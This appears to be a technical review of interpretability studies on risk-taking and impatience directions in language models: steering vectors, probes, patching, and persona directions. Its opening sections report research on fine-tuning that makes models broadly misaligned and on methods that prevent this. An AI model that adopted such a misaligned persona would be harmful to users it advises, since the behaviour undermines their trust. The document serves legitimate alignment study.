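Nadaf made the strongest attempt to show that the relevant directions exist before training. A direction taken from a misaligned model may only reflect the result of training, so Nadaf used the original Qwen2.5-14B. The model generated a neutral answer, then processed the same text after each of two instructions, one describing the writer as giving "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and the other as giving "carefully cautious and helpful guidance". Since the text was identical, the difference in activations could only come from how the instructions described the writer.

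Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and got a set of four directions for each field. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets, on a measure where 1 means two sets span the same space. Adding these persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding random vectors had no such effect.

Nadaf also examined the models that Turner and colleagues had trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf removed a component common to all fine-tuning and found a similarity of 0.90 between the directions in which the three had moved, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Training on risky financial advice also made bad medical answers more likely, and the reverse held to a lesser extent. Something about giving reckless advice evidently carries over from one field to another. But all these measurements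 come from one model.

### Removing a direction from activations or from weights

Nadaf also tried to prevent the model from becoming misaligned during training. Removing the persona directions from the activations at three layers throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. In a separate experiment, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. This had almost no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal.

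Even if training can't directly change activations along a persona direction, a later layer may convert the changes it does make into a change along that direction, as in the copying example in the previous section. Filtering the weight gradient prevents only the direct change, while removing the direction from the activations also removes changes that arise indirectly.

The two experiments were not perfectly matched, because the first trained adapters on seven types of weight matrix and the second on only two. In the first experiment, the model also no longer gave the bad advice it was trained to give, so the procedure may have stopped it from playing a bad character at all instead of keeping a narrow lesson from spreading. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The persona directions may therefore matter more for how misalignment develops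 than for how the model expresses it later, although removing them after training may just be a weaker intervention.

In the experiments on Gemma, Wang, Engels and colleagues found words related to caution near the vector that the adapter adds at layer 22. If training reaches a persona indirectly, that vector could be almost perpendicular to the persona direction at layer 22 and still activate the persona a few layers later. A fair comparison of the vector with the persona direction would also have to measure the shift in later layers.

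Whether fine-tuning moves a model toward a persona seems to depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, and at rank 1 the fine-tuning shift had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the persona direction. When they trained all the weights on the same data, only 0.3% were misaligned and the similarity was −0.10, so the model had moved slightly away from the persona. They think the persona is a shortcut that lowers the training loss when the method can change the model only a little, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow task directly.

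Most of the experiments with risky choices used LoRA, often on a single layer, which may have made this kind of shortcut more likely. But bad medical advice made Qwen models broadly misaligned even with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt found that misalignment didn't rise steadily with how explicit the harm was, so this result can't be explained simply by bad medical advice being more obviously harmful than insecure code.

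In a model fully fine-tuned on the medical advice, pushing the model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. Training can compensate for a fixed push by moving the model further towards the persona. Chen and colleagues had instead pushed models towards a trait during training by adding its persona vector. This reduced the training pressure to encode the trait in the weights and prevented the models from acquiring it.

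### Does the argument extend to gambles?

The advice datasets mix a taste for risk with harm to the user, so they bear only indirectly on lottery choices. Telling a stranger to put their emergency savings into volatile assets is careless with that person's money, while taking a coin flip for $100 over a sure $50 harms nobody. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) explicitly defines misaligned advice to include actions that are dangerous, dismissive of professional help or systematically biased towards harm. A model trained on such data could learn to play the role of a bad adviser, which might have little to do with its attitude to risk.

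Nadaf's persona directions have the same problem. The instructions contrast a reckless, harmful writer with a cautious, helpful one, so the directions probably already contain some risk attitude. Training on harmless gambles could move a model along them without making it more harmful.

One-letter answers also give a model little evidence about character. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two models on answers written in the voice of an evil character and compared them with models trained on incorrect advice. The evil voice caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Their strict definition of misalignment excluded answers that were merely wrong, which partly explains the low figure for incorrect advice, but the comparison still suggests that the manner of an answer matters, and an answer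 of "A" or "B" has no manner. However, the o3-mini experiment brought out a persona without giving the model any example answers to imitate.

The steering experiments in the previous section are harder to reconcile with the broad-character view. If risk-taking came with a wider character, vectors built from Big Five profiles or descriptions of thrill-seekers should have changed how models gambled, but they mainly changed how the models described themselves. The broad-character view might still be right if fine-tuning activates a persona in a way that those vectors can't. It also fits one result from the lottery experiments, in which a vector derived from preferences over gambles made the theft of cable television sound less serious.

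*Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that if fine-tuning adds a constant vector along an existing persona direction, it is equivalent to steering the model with that persona. Wang, Engels and colleagues found a nearly constant vector, so the remaining question is which direction it lies along. The obvious test is to train a model on gambles that harm nobody, then project the fine-tuning shift onto both a risk direction and a persona direction. No one seems to have published this comparison.

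The risk and persona directions probably overlap, so a shift along one of them doesn't show which one training changed. Suppose the risk direction is (1, 0) and the persona direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If training changes only risk attitude and moves the model by (2, 0), the shift along the persona direction is still 1.2. If training instead moves the model the same distance along the persona direction, to (1.2, 1.6), the shift along the risk direction is also 1.2. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by removing the risk component, which leaves nothing in the first case and (0, 1.6) in the second. They could then add that remainder to the original model and check whether it changes honesty, sarcasm or concern for the user, which a change in risk attitude alone should not affect.

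## Directions for impatience and long-term preference

Fine-tuning on choices can teach a model impatience as well as risk attitude. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take small rewards soon over larger ones later. If such training pushes a model along a direction it already had, the original model should also contain a direction for impatience. Two 2026 studies looked for one in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models and used it to steer them. The studies share an author, Justin Shenk, and use similar questions, so they aren't fully independent. Neither fine-tuned a model on impatient choices.

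### A direction from short-term and long-term answers

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) worked with Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, and turned off its written reasoning. They used 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. In a question about planning an initiative, for example, the choice is between what the team can deliver in 30 days and where it wants to be in 10 years. They ran the model on 400 of the questions, once with each answer, and averaged the activations over the answer's tokens. The direction is the average for long-term answers minus the average for short-term ones.

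Used as a probe, this direction correctly classified 96% of the answers to the other 100 questions. On 300 further questions without explicit time words, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of these questions is whether to contain the damage or redesign the architecture first when a system fails. The drop suggests that the direction relies partly on time words. Both figures are slightly inflated, because each comes from the layer that did best on those same questions. Logistic regression was more accurate, at 99% and 83.5%, but Mráz and Shenk steered only with the difference of averages.

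To steer the model, they showed it a question with both answers in random order and added a multiple of the direction at the last token of the prompt and at every token it generated. The unsteered model chose the long-term answer to 76.8% of the held-out questions. At layer 44, the strongest steering towards the long term raised this to 93.1%, and the strongest steering towards the short term lowered it to 33.7%.

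### The indifference multiplier

These test questions closely resemble the ones that produced the direction, so a second test used money. In the prompt, a user asked whether to take one sum now or another after a delay. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years.

For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated the indifference multiplier, which is how many times larger the later sum must be before the model recommends waiting. Suppose it recommends $100 now over $150 in a year, but recommends waiting for $200. The estimate is then √(1.5 × 2), or about 1.73, so the switch comes at about $173. Real answers don't always switch so cleanly, so the general formula takes an average over all the ratios tested:

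m = exp(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …)

Here qᵢ is the share of prompts at ratio i on which the model recommends taking the money now, and wᵢ is the width of the interval that ratio i covers on the logarithmic scale. In the example, qᵢ is 1 for ratios up to 1.5 and 0 for higher ratios, and the widths for the ratios up to 1.5 sum to the logarithm of 1.73.

With steering at layer 40, the average multipliers over the twelve delays were:

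| Steering | Multiplier | Later sum that matches $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | $834 |
| None | 2.67 | $267 |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | $112 |

At a delay where these averages hold, the unsteered model would recommend waiting for $300, but the model steered towards the short term would not. Only the model steered towards the long term would recommend waiting for $150.

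The results differed greatly between delays, which the averages don't show. At ten years, the model steered towards the short term always recommended the money now, even when the later sum was 100 times as large, so its multiplier was at least 100. This was more than 56 times the multiplier under long-term steering, which must therefore have been below about 1.79. If the multiplier equals (1 + r)^10, the yearly discount rate r was at least 58% under short-term steering and at most 6% under long-term steering.

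Steering had most of its effect at long delays. A change in the discount rate would produce this pattern, because (1 + r)^t is close to 1 for a delay of an hour at any plausible rate. But a vector that simply favoured answers with distant dates could also produce it, since the long-term answers used to compute the direction contained such dates. The prompt also asks for advice, so the results may reflect what the model recommends to users more than any impatience of its own.

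Mráz and Shenk built a separate direction at each of seven layers. The next table gives the gap in long-term choices on the held-out questions between the best pushes each way. It also gives the later sums that matched $100 now under the strongest pushes. These sums come from a repeat of the test in which the model sampled its answers at random. Without steering, the matching sum was $322.

| Layer | Gap in long-term choices | Short-term push | Long-term push |
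|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 points | $848 | $163 |
| 28 | 25.3 points | $1,095 | $146 |
| 32 | 37.6 points | $1,520 | $110 |
| 36 | 37.5 points | $1,208 | $112 |
| 40 | 28.0 points | $784 | $118 |
| 44 | 59.4 points | $1,008 | $236 |
| 48 | 25.7 points | $1,511 | $209 |

The best layer depends on the task. Layer 44 gave by far the largest gap on the held-out questions, but steering toward the long term there increased patience with money much less than steering at layer 32. Still, the vector from any one of these layers changed both kinds of choice in the intended direction. This is better evidence for a general direction than the lottery experiments by Zhu and colleagues, because their best results on choices and ratings came from vectors at different layers.

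### Random vectors, large pushes and other meanings

As a control, Mráz and Shenk added a random vector of the same length at right angles to the direction. The random vector moved the share of long-term choices by at most 5.6 percentage points, compared with 43 points for the short-term push at layer 44.

The control is less reassuring for money. With the real direction, the multiplier under a short-term push was 4.55 to 14.46 times the one under a long-term push, depending on the layer. With random vectors, the same ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. A ratio of 0.39 means that reversing a random vector changed the multiplier by a factor of about 2.6. The effects of the random vectors had no consistent sign, so they can't explain the main result, but one random vector per layer gives a poor estimate of how large such effects can get.

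The pushes were also very large. The strongest had a length of 128, which was 63% of the residual stream's average length at layer 24 (202) and 36% at layer 48 (355). In the repeat at layer 44 with random sampling, the model failed to give a recognisable choice 12.2% of the time under the strongest long-term push, up from 6.6% without steering.

Steering also had side effects on travel planning. Mráz and Shenk gave the model 180 requests for itineraries and counted how many common-sense checks its plans passed. Moderate long-term steering raised the pass rate, while short-term steering lowered it. The strongest long-term steering also lowered it, probably because the text was becoming incoherent.

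The main uncertainty is what the direction represents. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers tend to be more abstract, strategic and preventive, while short-term ones tend to be more urgent and reactive, so steering might change the general style of answers. The money test makes it less likely that steering changes only style, since $200 in a year is no more abstract than $100 now. But it doesn't show how much of the direction concerns time.

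Braun avoided most of this problem by building a vector for short-sightedness from pairs of texts that both offered $10 now or $100 in a week. The texts in each pair differed only in the letter of the chosen answer, so the wording of the options couldn't make one more abstract or urgent than the other. Running Qwen3-32B on such pairs would show whether its direction still appears without the differences in style.

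### Locating the layers by activation patching

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied which parts of a model turn information about time into a choice. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small 36-layer model that never writes out its reasoning before answering. They mainly used activation patching, which copies part of a model's activations from one prompt into its processing of another. If the answer changes, the copied part affects the choice.

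In one pair of prompts, the model chose between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. When the prompt told it to pick whatever gave the greatest benefit within 8 months, it took the $20,000. Without that sentence, it took the $500,000. The researchers could patch in two ways. They could copy activations from the prompt with the deadline into the other one and see whether the choice moved towards the $20,000, or copy in the opposite direction and see whether the effect of the deadline disappeared. They measured these as

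recovery = (y_patched − y_without) / (y_with − y_without)

disruption = (y_with − y_patched) / (y_with − y_without)

where y is the gap between the model's scores for the early and late options. For example, let the gap be 4 with the deadline and −6 without it. If copying one layer's attention output into the prompt without the deadline raises the gap from −6 to −3, the recovery is 3/10 = 0.3. If the opposite copy lowers the gap from 4 to −1, the disruption is 5/10 = 0.5.

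Over 71 pairs, the attention output of layer 24 had the largest effect, with a disruption of about 0.56. The attention output of layer 21 and the MLP outputs of layers 31 and 35 came next. For the attention layers, disruption was larger than recovery. Corrupting them did a lot of damage, but restoring one didn't bring back the original choice, which suggests that the model carries the information along several routes.

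Rios-Sialer and colleagues emphasise that four methods, including probes and gradient-based estimates, all point to layers 17 to 35, but this range is more than half of the model, so the agreement is fairly loose. The repeated appearance of layer 24's attention is more informative. Layer 24's attention also had a large effect in a separate experiment, in which the model classified goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef as short-term or long-term.

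Most of the patching evidence concerns deadlines in the prompt rather than impatience. Even a perfectly patient agent would take the $20,000 if only money that arrived within 8 months counted. Both prompts had a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and only 10 pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those 10 pairs, patching the MLP outputs had little effect, and the effect of patching attention outputs was concentrated at layers 21 and 22. The MLP layers may therefore mainly process the deadline. Ten pairs is a small sample for locating the model's default preference.

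When the deadline was between one and five years, this model chose the 10-year option about half the time, even though only the 6-month option could pay out before the deadline. Its answers depended mostly on which option was listed first. Without a deadline, it chose the larger, later sum about 96% of the time.

To compare models with people, the researchers gave two related models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. In its formula, a sum A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means more impatience. The models had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for ordinary people. This means $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to a person.

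The same formula gives a benchmark for the larger Qwen3-32B. Someone with a k of 0.013 would have an average multiplier of about 3.5 over the twelve delays in the money test. The unsteered model's average was 2.67, so it was somewhat more patient than this person. Steering it towards the short term made it much less patient. The comparison is rough because the formula may not hold for delays as long as ten years.

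### Reading at layer 26 and steering at layers 19 to 22

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of answers without time words. A probe at layer 26 correctly classified 99.2% of held-out answers and more than 95% of answers to questions that did use time words. Transfer was worse in Qwen3-32B, where probes trained on questions with time words were less accurate on questions without them. This fits the idea that a probe trained on explicit dates partly learns the dates, although the two studies used different models.

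For steering, they took the difference of averages at layer 26 and added the same vector at other layers. They tested this by comparing the average log-probability per token of a long-term and a short-term answer to 20 questions. Without steering, the difference was 0.17. Adding the vector at layer 22 with strength 50 raised it by 1.22, to 1.39. Since e^1.22 is about 3.4, they describe this as a 3.4-fold change in the relative odds of the long-term answer.

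This figure is an average per token, so it doesn't show how the odds of choosing a whole answer changed or mean that the model chose the long term 3.4 times as often. The researchers also report no comparison with random vectors, although a strength of 50 may be large for a small model.

Layers 19 to 22 were the best places to add the vector. At a strength of 20, the score was 0.72 at layers 19 and 21 but only 0.40 at layer 26, where the vector came from. The model's written advice showed a similar pattern. An AI judge rated the answers to 13 open questions from −10 for short-term thinking to +10 for long-term thinking. Adding the vector in the short-term direction at a strength of 50 lowered the average rating by 5.7 points at layer 19 but only 0.1 at layer 26.

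The patching results suggest a reason. Copying the whole residual stream just before the answer had little effect below about layer 20 but almost fully switched the choice by layer 24. By layer 26 the choice is mostly settled, so a probe can read it easily, but a vector added there can't affect the earlier attention layers that turned the information into a choice.

Part of the difference may arise simply because the residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer, as it did in Qwen3-32B, so a steering vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the stream in later layers. The larger model also did not show the same order. Its difference-of-averages probe was most accurate at layers 24 and 32, while steering worked best at layer 44 for choices between answers and around layer 32 for money. Both studies found that the best layer for reading a direction can differ from the best layer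 for steering, but they disagree on whether steering works best at an earlier layer.

### Why a curved representation limits a straight vector

A time horizon can be anything from seconds to centuries. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded activations for 4,588 prompts with various time horizons or none, and plotted them along the two axes on which they varied most. The activations formed clusters ordered by horizon length, but along a curve rather than a straight line.

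Suppose time horizons lie on a half-circle of radius 10, with one day at (−10, 0), one year at (0, 10) and one century at (10, 0). Subtracting the point for a day from the point for a century gives (20, 0), so the steering direction, scaled to unit length, is v = (1, 0).

This direction works well for a prompt about one year. A push of 2 moves the activations to (2, 10), which is very close to the curve and slightly nearer the century. For a prompt about one day, the same push moves them to (−8, 0). The nearest point on the curve is still one day, so the push has moved the activations off the curve without lengthening the horizon. A push of 10 moves them to (0, 0), which is equally far from every horizon. The activations return to the curve only at a push of 20, which takes them to a century and skips the horizons in between.

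To follow the curve from one day to a century, steering would have to point up, then right, then down. A straight vector can therefore switch between the two ends but can't reliably set a horizon in between. Its effect also depends on where the prompt starts.

Text from Qwen3-4B became incoherent at a strength of 60. Curvature might explain this, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest, but a large enough push can ruin a model's output even if the representation is straight. Up to a strength of 50, the score kept rising, and a linear probe separated short-term from long-term answers almost perfectly. So the choice between two answers may be close to linear even if the scale of time horizons is not.

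The curve itself is also uncertain. The researchers caution that their evidence is two-dimensional plots of a 2,560-dimensional space, which can distort shapes. They did not formally test the geometry.

They also found that the main axis for time seemed to reverse between places in the prompt. If so, a vector added at every token would lengthen the horizon at some tokens and shorten it at others. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so some of the reversals could come from the analysis, even though the researchers matched signs between neighbouring layers or positions.

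The order became stable at the end of the user's message. At that point, the activations reflected the horizon but did not yet separate prompts by the option the model would choose. Three tokens later, at the start of the model's reply, they clearly separated the two choices. A vector for the horizon might therefore differ from a vector for the final choice, even within a single prompt.

### Training on impatient choices

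No research paper seems to report fine-tuning a model on impatient choices and measuring how its activations shift, though an informal write-up may exist. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The two Qwen3 studies show that a vector can make a model more or less patient, but training might produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Fine-tuning Gemma on risky choices added a nearly constant vector, although short-sighted choices could change a model differently.

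The measurement should be feasible. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that traces of training on false facts remained detectable even when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model, before any chat training, although the total shift was then much larger. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen3-4B to choose small early rewards, measure the resulting shift on neutral text, and see how much of it lies along the known impatience direction.

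A second model trained on patient choices should move the opposite way. A third, trained on money choices with no consistent preference, would show how much of the shift comes from the topic and format. Adding the measured shift to the original model's activations would test whether the shift reproduces the change in behaviour.

### Risk and impatience in one model

No paper seems to compare separately built directions for risk attitude and impatience in the same model. The existing vectors can't be compared either, because Zhu and colleagues found their risk vectors in Gemma-2-9B, not in a Qwen3 model. Activation entries have no shared meaning across separately trained models, so a cosine similarity between their vectors would be uninformative.

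Other studies cover only one of the two traits. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) trains models to match people's attitudes to risk and lists time discounting among the topics it does not explore. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares a risk vector with vectors for autonomy, tool use, deference and persistence, but not impatience. It also warns that similarities between vectors from different layers are hard to interpret.

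The closest evidence comes from Leng and Nguyen, who found a "risk axis" that also affected impatience. Their result shows that steering one trait can change the other, but it doesn't show whether the two traits have the same direction.

The overlap could be large because a delayed payment is also uncertain. A risk-neutral, perfectly patient agent might believe that a promised payment has a 5% chance of falling through each year. The chance of receiving it after ten years is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the agent would need a promise of about $167 in ten years to give up $100 now. If the yearly chance is 37%, it would need about $10,000, which is 100 times the immediate payment and matches the limit of the money test. A vector that lowers a model's estimate of the chance that promised payments arrive could therefore be mistaken for one that makes the model extremely impatient.

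Researchers could separate risk attitude from impatience by building a risk direction from gambles that all pay out at once, and an impatience direction from payments that are certain to arrive. They would record both at the same layer and token. A high cosine similarity would suggest a common representation, but a low one wouldn't rule out a connection. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared their time direction with one that tracks mistakes in a chain of reasoning. No cosine similarity between the two differed significantly from zero, yet the time probe predicted mistakes with 73% accuracy at layer 10.

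The comparison therefore also needs a behavioural test, in which each vector is used to steer the model's choices about both immediate gambles and guaranteed delayed payments. If the risk vector changed only choices about gambles and the impatience vector only choices about delayed payments, the two traits would be separable in that model. If each vector changed both kinds of choice, ablating one direction while steering along the other would help show whether their effects depend on the same later steps.

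## Whether a direction that can be read or steered is one the model uses

Someone who claims to have found "the" risk direction in a model could mean any of three things. The first is that a probe can read the model's risk attitude along that direction. The second is that adding the direction changes the model's choices. The third is that the model's choices depend on the direction even when nobody adds it.

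Researchers differ on how much evidence is needed to show that a model uses a direction. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, argue that reading a property is not enough and that a steering test should be required. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that even successful steering doesn't show what a vector represents, because many different vectors have the same effect. The shared-direction view is partly a claim about the original model, so it needs evidence that this model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

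### What reading and steering measure

The earlier formula for how a vector changes the gap between two answers also works for the difference between two prompts. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations on two similar prompts, and let v have length 1. The direction v then contributes roughly

((h₁ − h₂)·v) × (g·v)

to the difference in the gap. A probe measures how far apart the activations lie along v, and steering measures g·v, the sensitivity of the answer to a push along v. The model uses v to treat the prompts differently only if neither is zero.

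Suppose a model gambles on one prompt and plays safe on another, and the gap differs by 5 between them. If the activations differ by 4 along v and g·v is 1.1, v accounts for 4.4 of the 5. If g·v is 0 instead, a probe can still easily read the difference in activations along v, but v contributes nothing to the difference in the gap. If g·v is 1.1 but the activations don't differ along v, a push of 2 along v raises the gap by 2.2, even though v contributes nothing to the original difference.

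The experiments described so far mostly show either that a direction can be read or that it can be steered. The probe that sorted short-term from long-term answers in Qwen3-32B shows that the activations differ between the two. The steering experiments on lotteries, card games and delayed payments show that moving activations along a direction changes the answers, as do the vectors that training on risky choices adds to Gemma 3 12B. Nobody seems to have checked whether the original Gemma's activations lie further along such a vector when it is about to gamble. If they don't, training has added a direction that affects the model's choices but that the model rarely used before. The patching experiments on Qwen3-4B come closer to showing what the model ordinarily uses, because they copied activations it had produced by itself, but they mostly concerned deadlines in the prompt.

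### Readable, but with little effect on wagers

Walsh and Barkett studied the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still hold, than after a realized loss, when they have sold the share. One explanation is that a paper loss leaves the account open, so the next gamble offers a chance to break even. In 2016, the economist Alex Imas used this distinction to explain why some earlier studies had found more risk-taking after losses and others had found less.

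The researchers told 25 language models about past gains and losses, and asked each for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The answers depended on this history. The models wagered more after larger realized losses than after small ones, whereas people become more careful.

They then examined activations in Gemma 3 4B. They wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or settled, and took the difference between the two versions' average activations at layer 18 as a direction. In 91% of another 756 pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 93% for 28 new pairs written by a different model, but lower for prompts that asked for a wager or investment choice, at 81% of 324 pairs and 75% of 12.

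The status was readable but hardly predicted what the model did. The distance between paired prompts along the direction was almost uncorrelated with the difference in their wagers (r = 0.07) or risk preferences (r = 0.001). Across all prompts, wagers rose by 84 francs per standard deviation along the direction, but this fell to a non-significant 5 francs after the researchers controlled for the topic, the amount and other features of the prompt.

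Steering had little effect either. The researchers added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts, at strengths from −50 (towards a paper outcome) to 150 (towards a realized one). The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards a paper outcome or a realized one, so the rise can't be due to what the direction represents.

The results for risk preferences are slightly less clear. Their average change was +0.09 at strength −50 and fell steadily to −0.08 at 150. This decline is in the direction expected from the human effect, but the total difference of 0.17 on a five-point scale is tiny, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

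A control experiment makes the null result harder to interpret. The researchers asked the model directly whether each outcome was realized or paper, while steering it with a similar vector. Steering towards "realized" at strength 100 raised the share of that answer from 14% to 20%, and steering equally hard the other way lowered it to 12%. If steering barely changes the answer to a question about the status itself, it can't be expected to change a wager that depends on the status only indirectly. The steering may have been too weak or applied in the wrong place, since the researchers tried only one layer and one token. They also warn that some of the control prompts contained the same instruction twice.

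The control contains one good example of information that a model has but doesn't use. Without steering, Gemma answered the direct question correctly only 52% of the time, although its activations put most of the same pairs in the right order.

These results are more a reason to be cautious about probes than evidence against a risk direction. Whether a loss is settled is a fact about the story, and an agent with a fixed attitude to risk might have no reason to bet differently in either case.

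### Adding and removing a betting direction

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, found much larger effects. Their slot machine paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so a player lost 10% of the money bet on average. Llama-3.1-8B started each of 6,400 games with $100. It went bankrupt in 211 of them and stopped voluntarily in the rest.

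The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network used to find the "toxic persona", to break the activations at layers 25 to 31 into separate features. Of these, 3,365 differed clearly between games that ended in bankruptcy and games that the model chose to stop. They then patched individual features, replacing a feature's value with its average in one of the two groups, and had the model decide again.

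The study identified 361 "safe" and 80 "risky" features that changed the model's behaviour. Patching the safe ones raised the rate of stopping by 28% to 30% and, in risky situations, lowered the bankruptcy rate by 14%. Patching the risky ones raised the bankruptcy rate by 12%.

These averages probably overstate the effects, because they include only features selected for having a significant effect. With 30 trials per condition, a stopping rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so some features will look influential by luck when researchers test more than a thousand.

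A 2026 revision of the study contains a better test. Lee and colleagues compared three directions in Llama and in Gemma-2-9B, and measured the share of its balance that the model bet:

- For the betting direction, they first predicted each bet from the balance and the round number. They then took the average activations for bets well above the prediction and subtracted the average for bets well below it.
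- For the sparse-feature direction, they fitted a regression that read the model's risk-taking from 200 autoencoder features. On Gemma, the features predicted 17% of the variation in risk-taking, compared with 14% for the record of the game.
- The balance direction tracked how much money was left and how long the game had lasted.

They added each direction at six neighbouring layers, in steps of 3% of the typical activation length at that layer. The strongest push was three steps, or 9%. This is much smaller than the largest pushes in the impatience experiments, although those acted at a single layer. The table gives the results for Gemma, in percentage points of the balance.

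| Direction | Adding one step | Removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Betting | +4.6 | −3.7 |
| Sparse features | +0.8 (within the random range) | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Balance | +0.7 (within the random range) | +4.6 |

Removing the betting direction cut the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma, and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama. At the strongest dose, adding the direction to Llama had a clearly larger effect than adding random vectors.

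The sparse-feature direction is another that could be read but not steered. The autoencoder seems to have been the problem. When the researchers fitted the same regression to the raw activations, the resulting direction raised bets from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3, though they didn't compare it with random vectors. The choice of layer mattered for steering time preference, but it doesn't explain this failure, because the sparse-feature direction also failed at the six layers where the betting direction worked. A failed steering experiment may therefore reflect how the researchers built the vector more than whether the model uses the property. This applies to the realization experiment too.

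The balance direction shows the opposite problem. Adding it had no more effect than adding a random vector, but removing it changed the bets considerably, so steering alone would have missed the direction's effect.

The own-choice vectors from the card game might have represented how favourable the game was instead of how bold the player was. Correcting for the balance and round number removes part of this problem for the betting direction, but recent wins and losses or the prompt's wording could still influence it. A bolder bet is also a larger number, so the surface cues that mattered in the card game may matter here too.

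Removing the component also has a weakness, because zero may not be a neutral value for it. If Gemma's activations normally have a component of about 5 along the betting direction, removing it is equivalent to adding about −5 on every prompt. The fall in betting could then be the result of steering towards caution, and wouldn't show that the model uses the direction to decide how much to bet. Removing only half of the component lowered Gemma's average bet to 2.6%, about as far as removing all of it, so the effect isn't proportional to the amount removed.

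A better test would replace the component with its average over many games. This keeps the typical value and removes only the differences between situations. If Gemma uses the direction to set its bets, the average bet should stay roughly the same, but bets should vary less between situations.

Even so, this is the best available evidence that a model's ordinary risk-taking depends on a particular direction. The evidence concerns bet sizes on a slot machine, and the removal experiment doesn't show whether the same direction affects how the model describes itself.

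### Different vectors with the same effect

More than one direction can pass the steering test. In the *Interim Research Report*, for example, the directly trained vector and the LoRA vector both made Gemma more cautious, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

Wang and colleagues found larger differences in the function task, where the model has to work out what an unfamiliar code name stands for. The obvious candidate for the right vector is the average activation for the real function's name, such as "divide_by_four", minus the activation for the code name. This difference vector works well in early layers, but the learned vectors had very low similarity with it. They were no closer to the difference vector for their own function than to those for other functions. Learned vectors from different random seeds also had low similarity with each other. If training on choices works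 the same way, the vector from any one run is one of many that would have worked.

The most extreme example comes from an informal 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, an old and very small model. The experiment started with a vector that made the model answer in code when added at layer 8. An algorithm then searched for other vectors that led to the same activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. It found more than 800 that made the model write code.

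Steering vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on an output. Suppose an output depends only on the first of three numbers. Adding (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (1, −1, 0) raises that number by 1, so all three vectors change the output equally. But the first two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the first and third are perpendicular. More generally, adding a vector perpendicular to the output's gradient g to a steering vector v doesn't change g·v, the first-order effect on the output.

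*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that perpendicular changes to a vector, other ways of extracting it and more varied prompts all failed to single out one direction. The vectors still steered reliably, so the paper calls the limitation "representational, not functional". It didn't test whether extra constraints, such as requiring vectors to be sparse, would identify a unique direction.

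Vectors also differ in how well they work. The uneven results described earlier came from Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, but other models show the same problem. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that the effectiveness of vectors trained on one example each, including some for Gemma-2-2B, varied widely with the choice of example. A single weak vector is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a direction, and when a vector works well, the reason may partly be a lucky choice of training data.

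### Could the vectors share one effective component?

A supporter of the shared-direction view can reply that the vectors differ only in parts that don't matter. In the small example, all three vectors contain the same useful component, (1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity of 0.5 between Gemma's two safety vectors also fits this view well. If each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a common risk direction, and their remaining parts were unrelated, their similarity with each other would be 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. About half of each vector's squared length would then lie along the common direction.

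Some evidence from other behaviours supports the reply. In the work on single-example vectors, vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity, but in one setting the points on the straight line between two of them worked as well as the two vectors themselves. A shared component would produce this result, because every point on the line would contain it.

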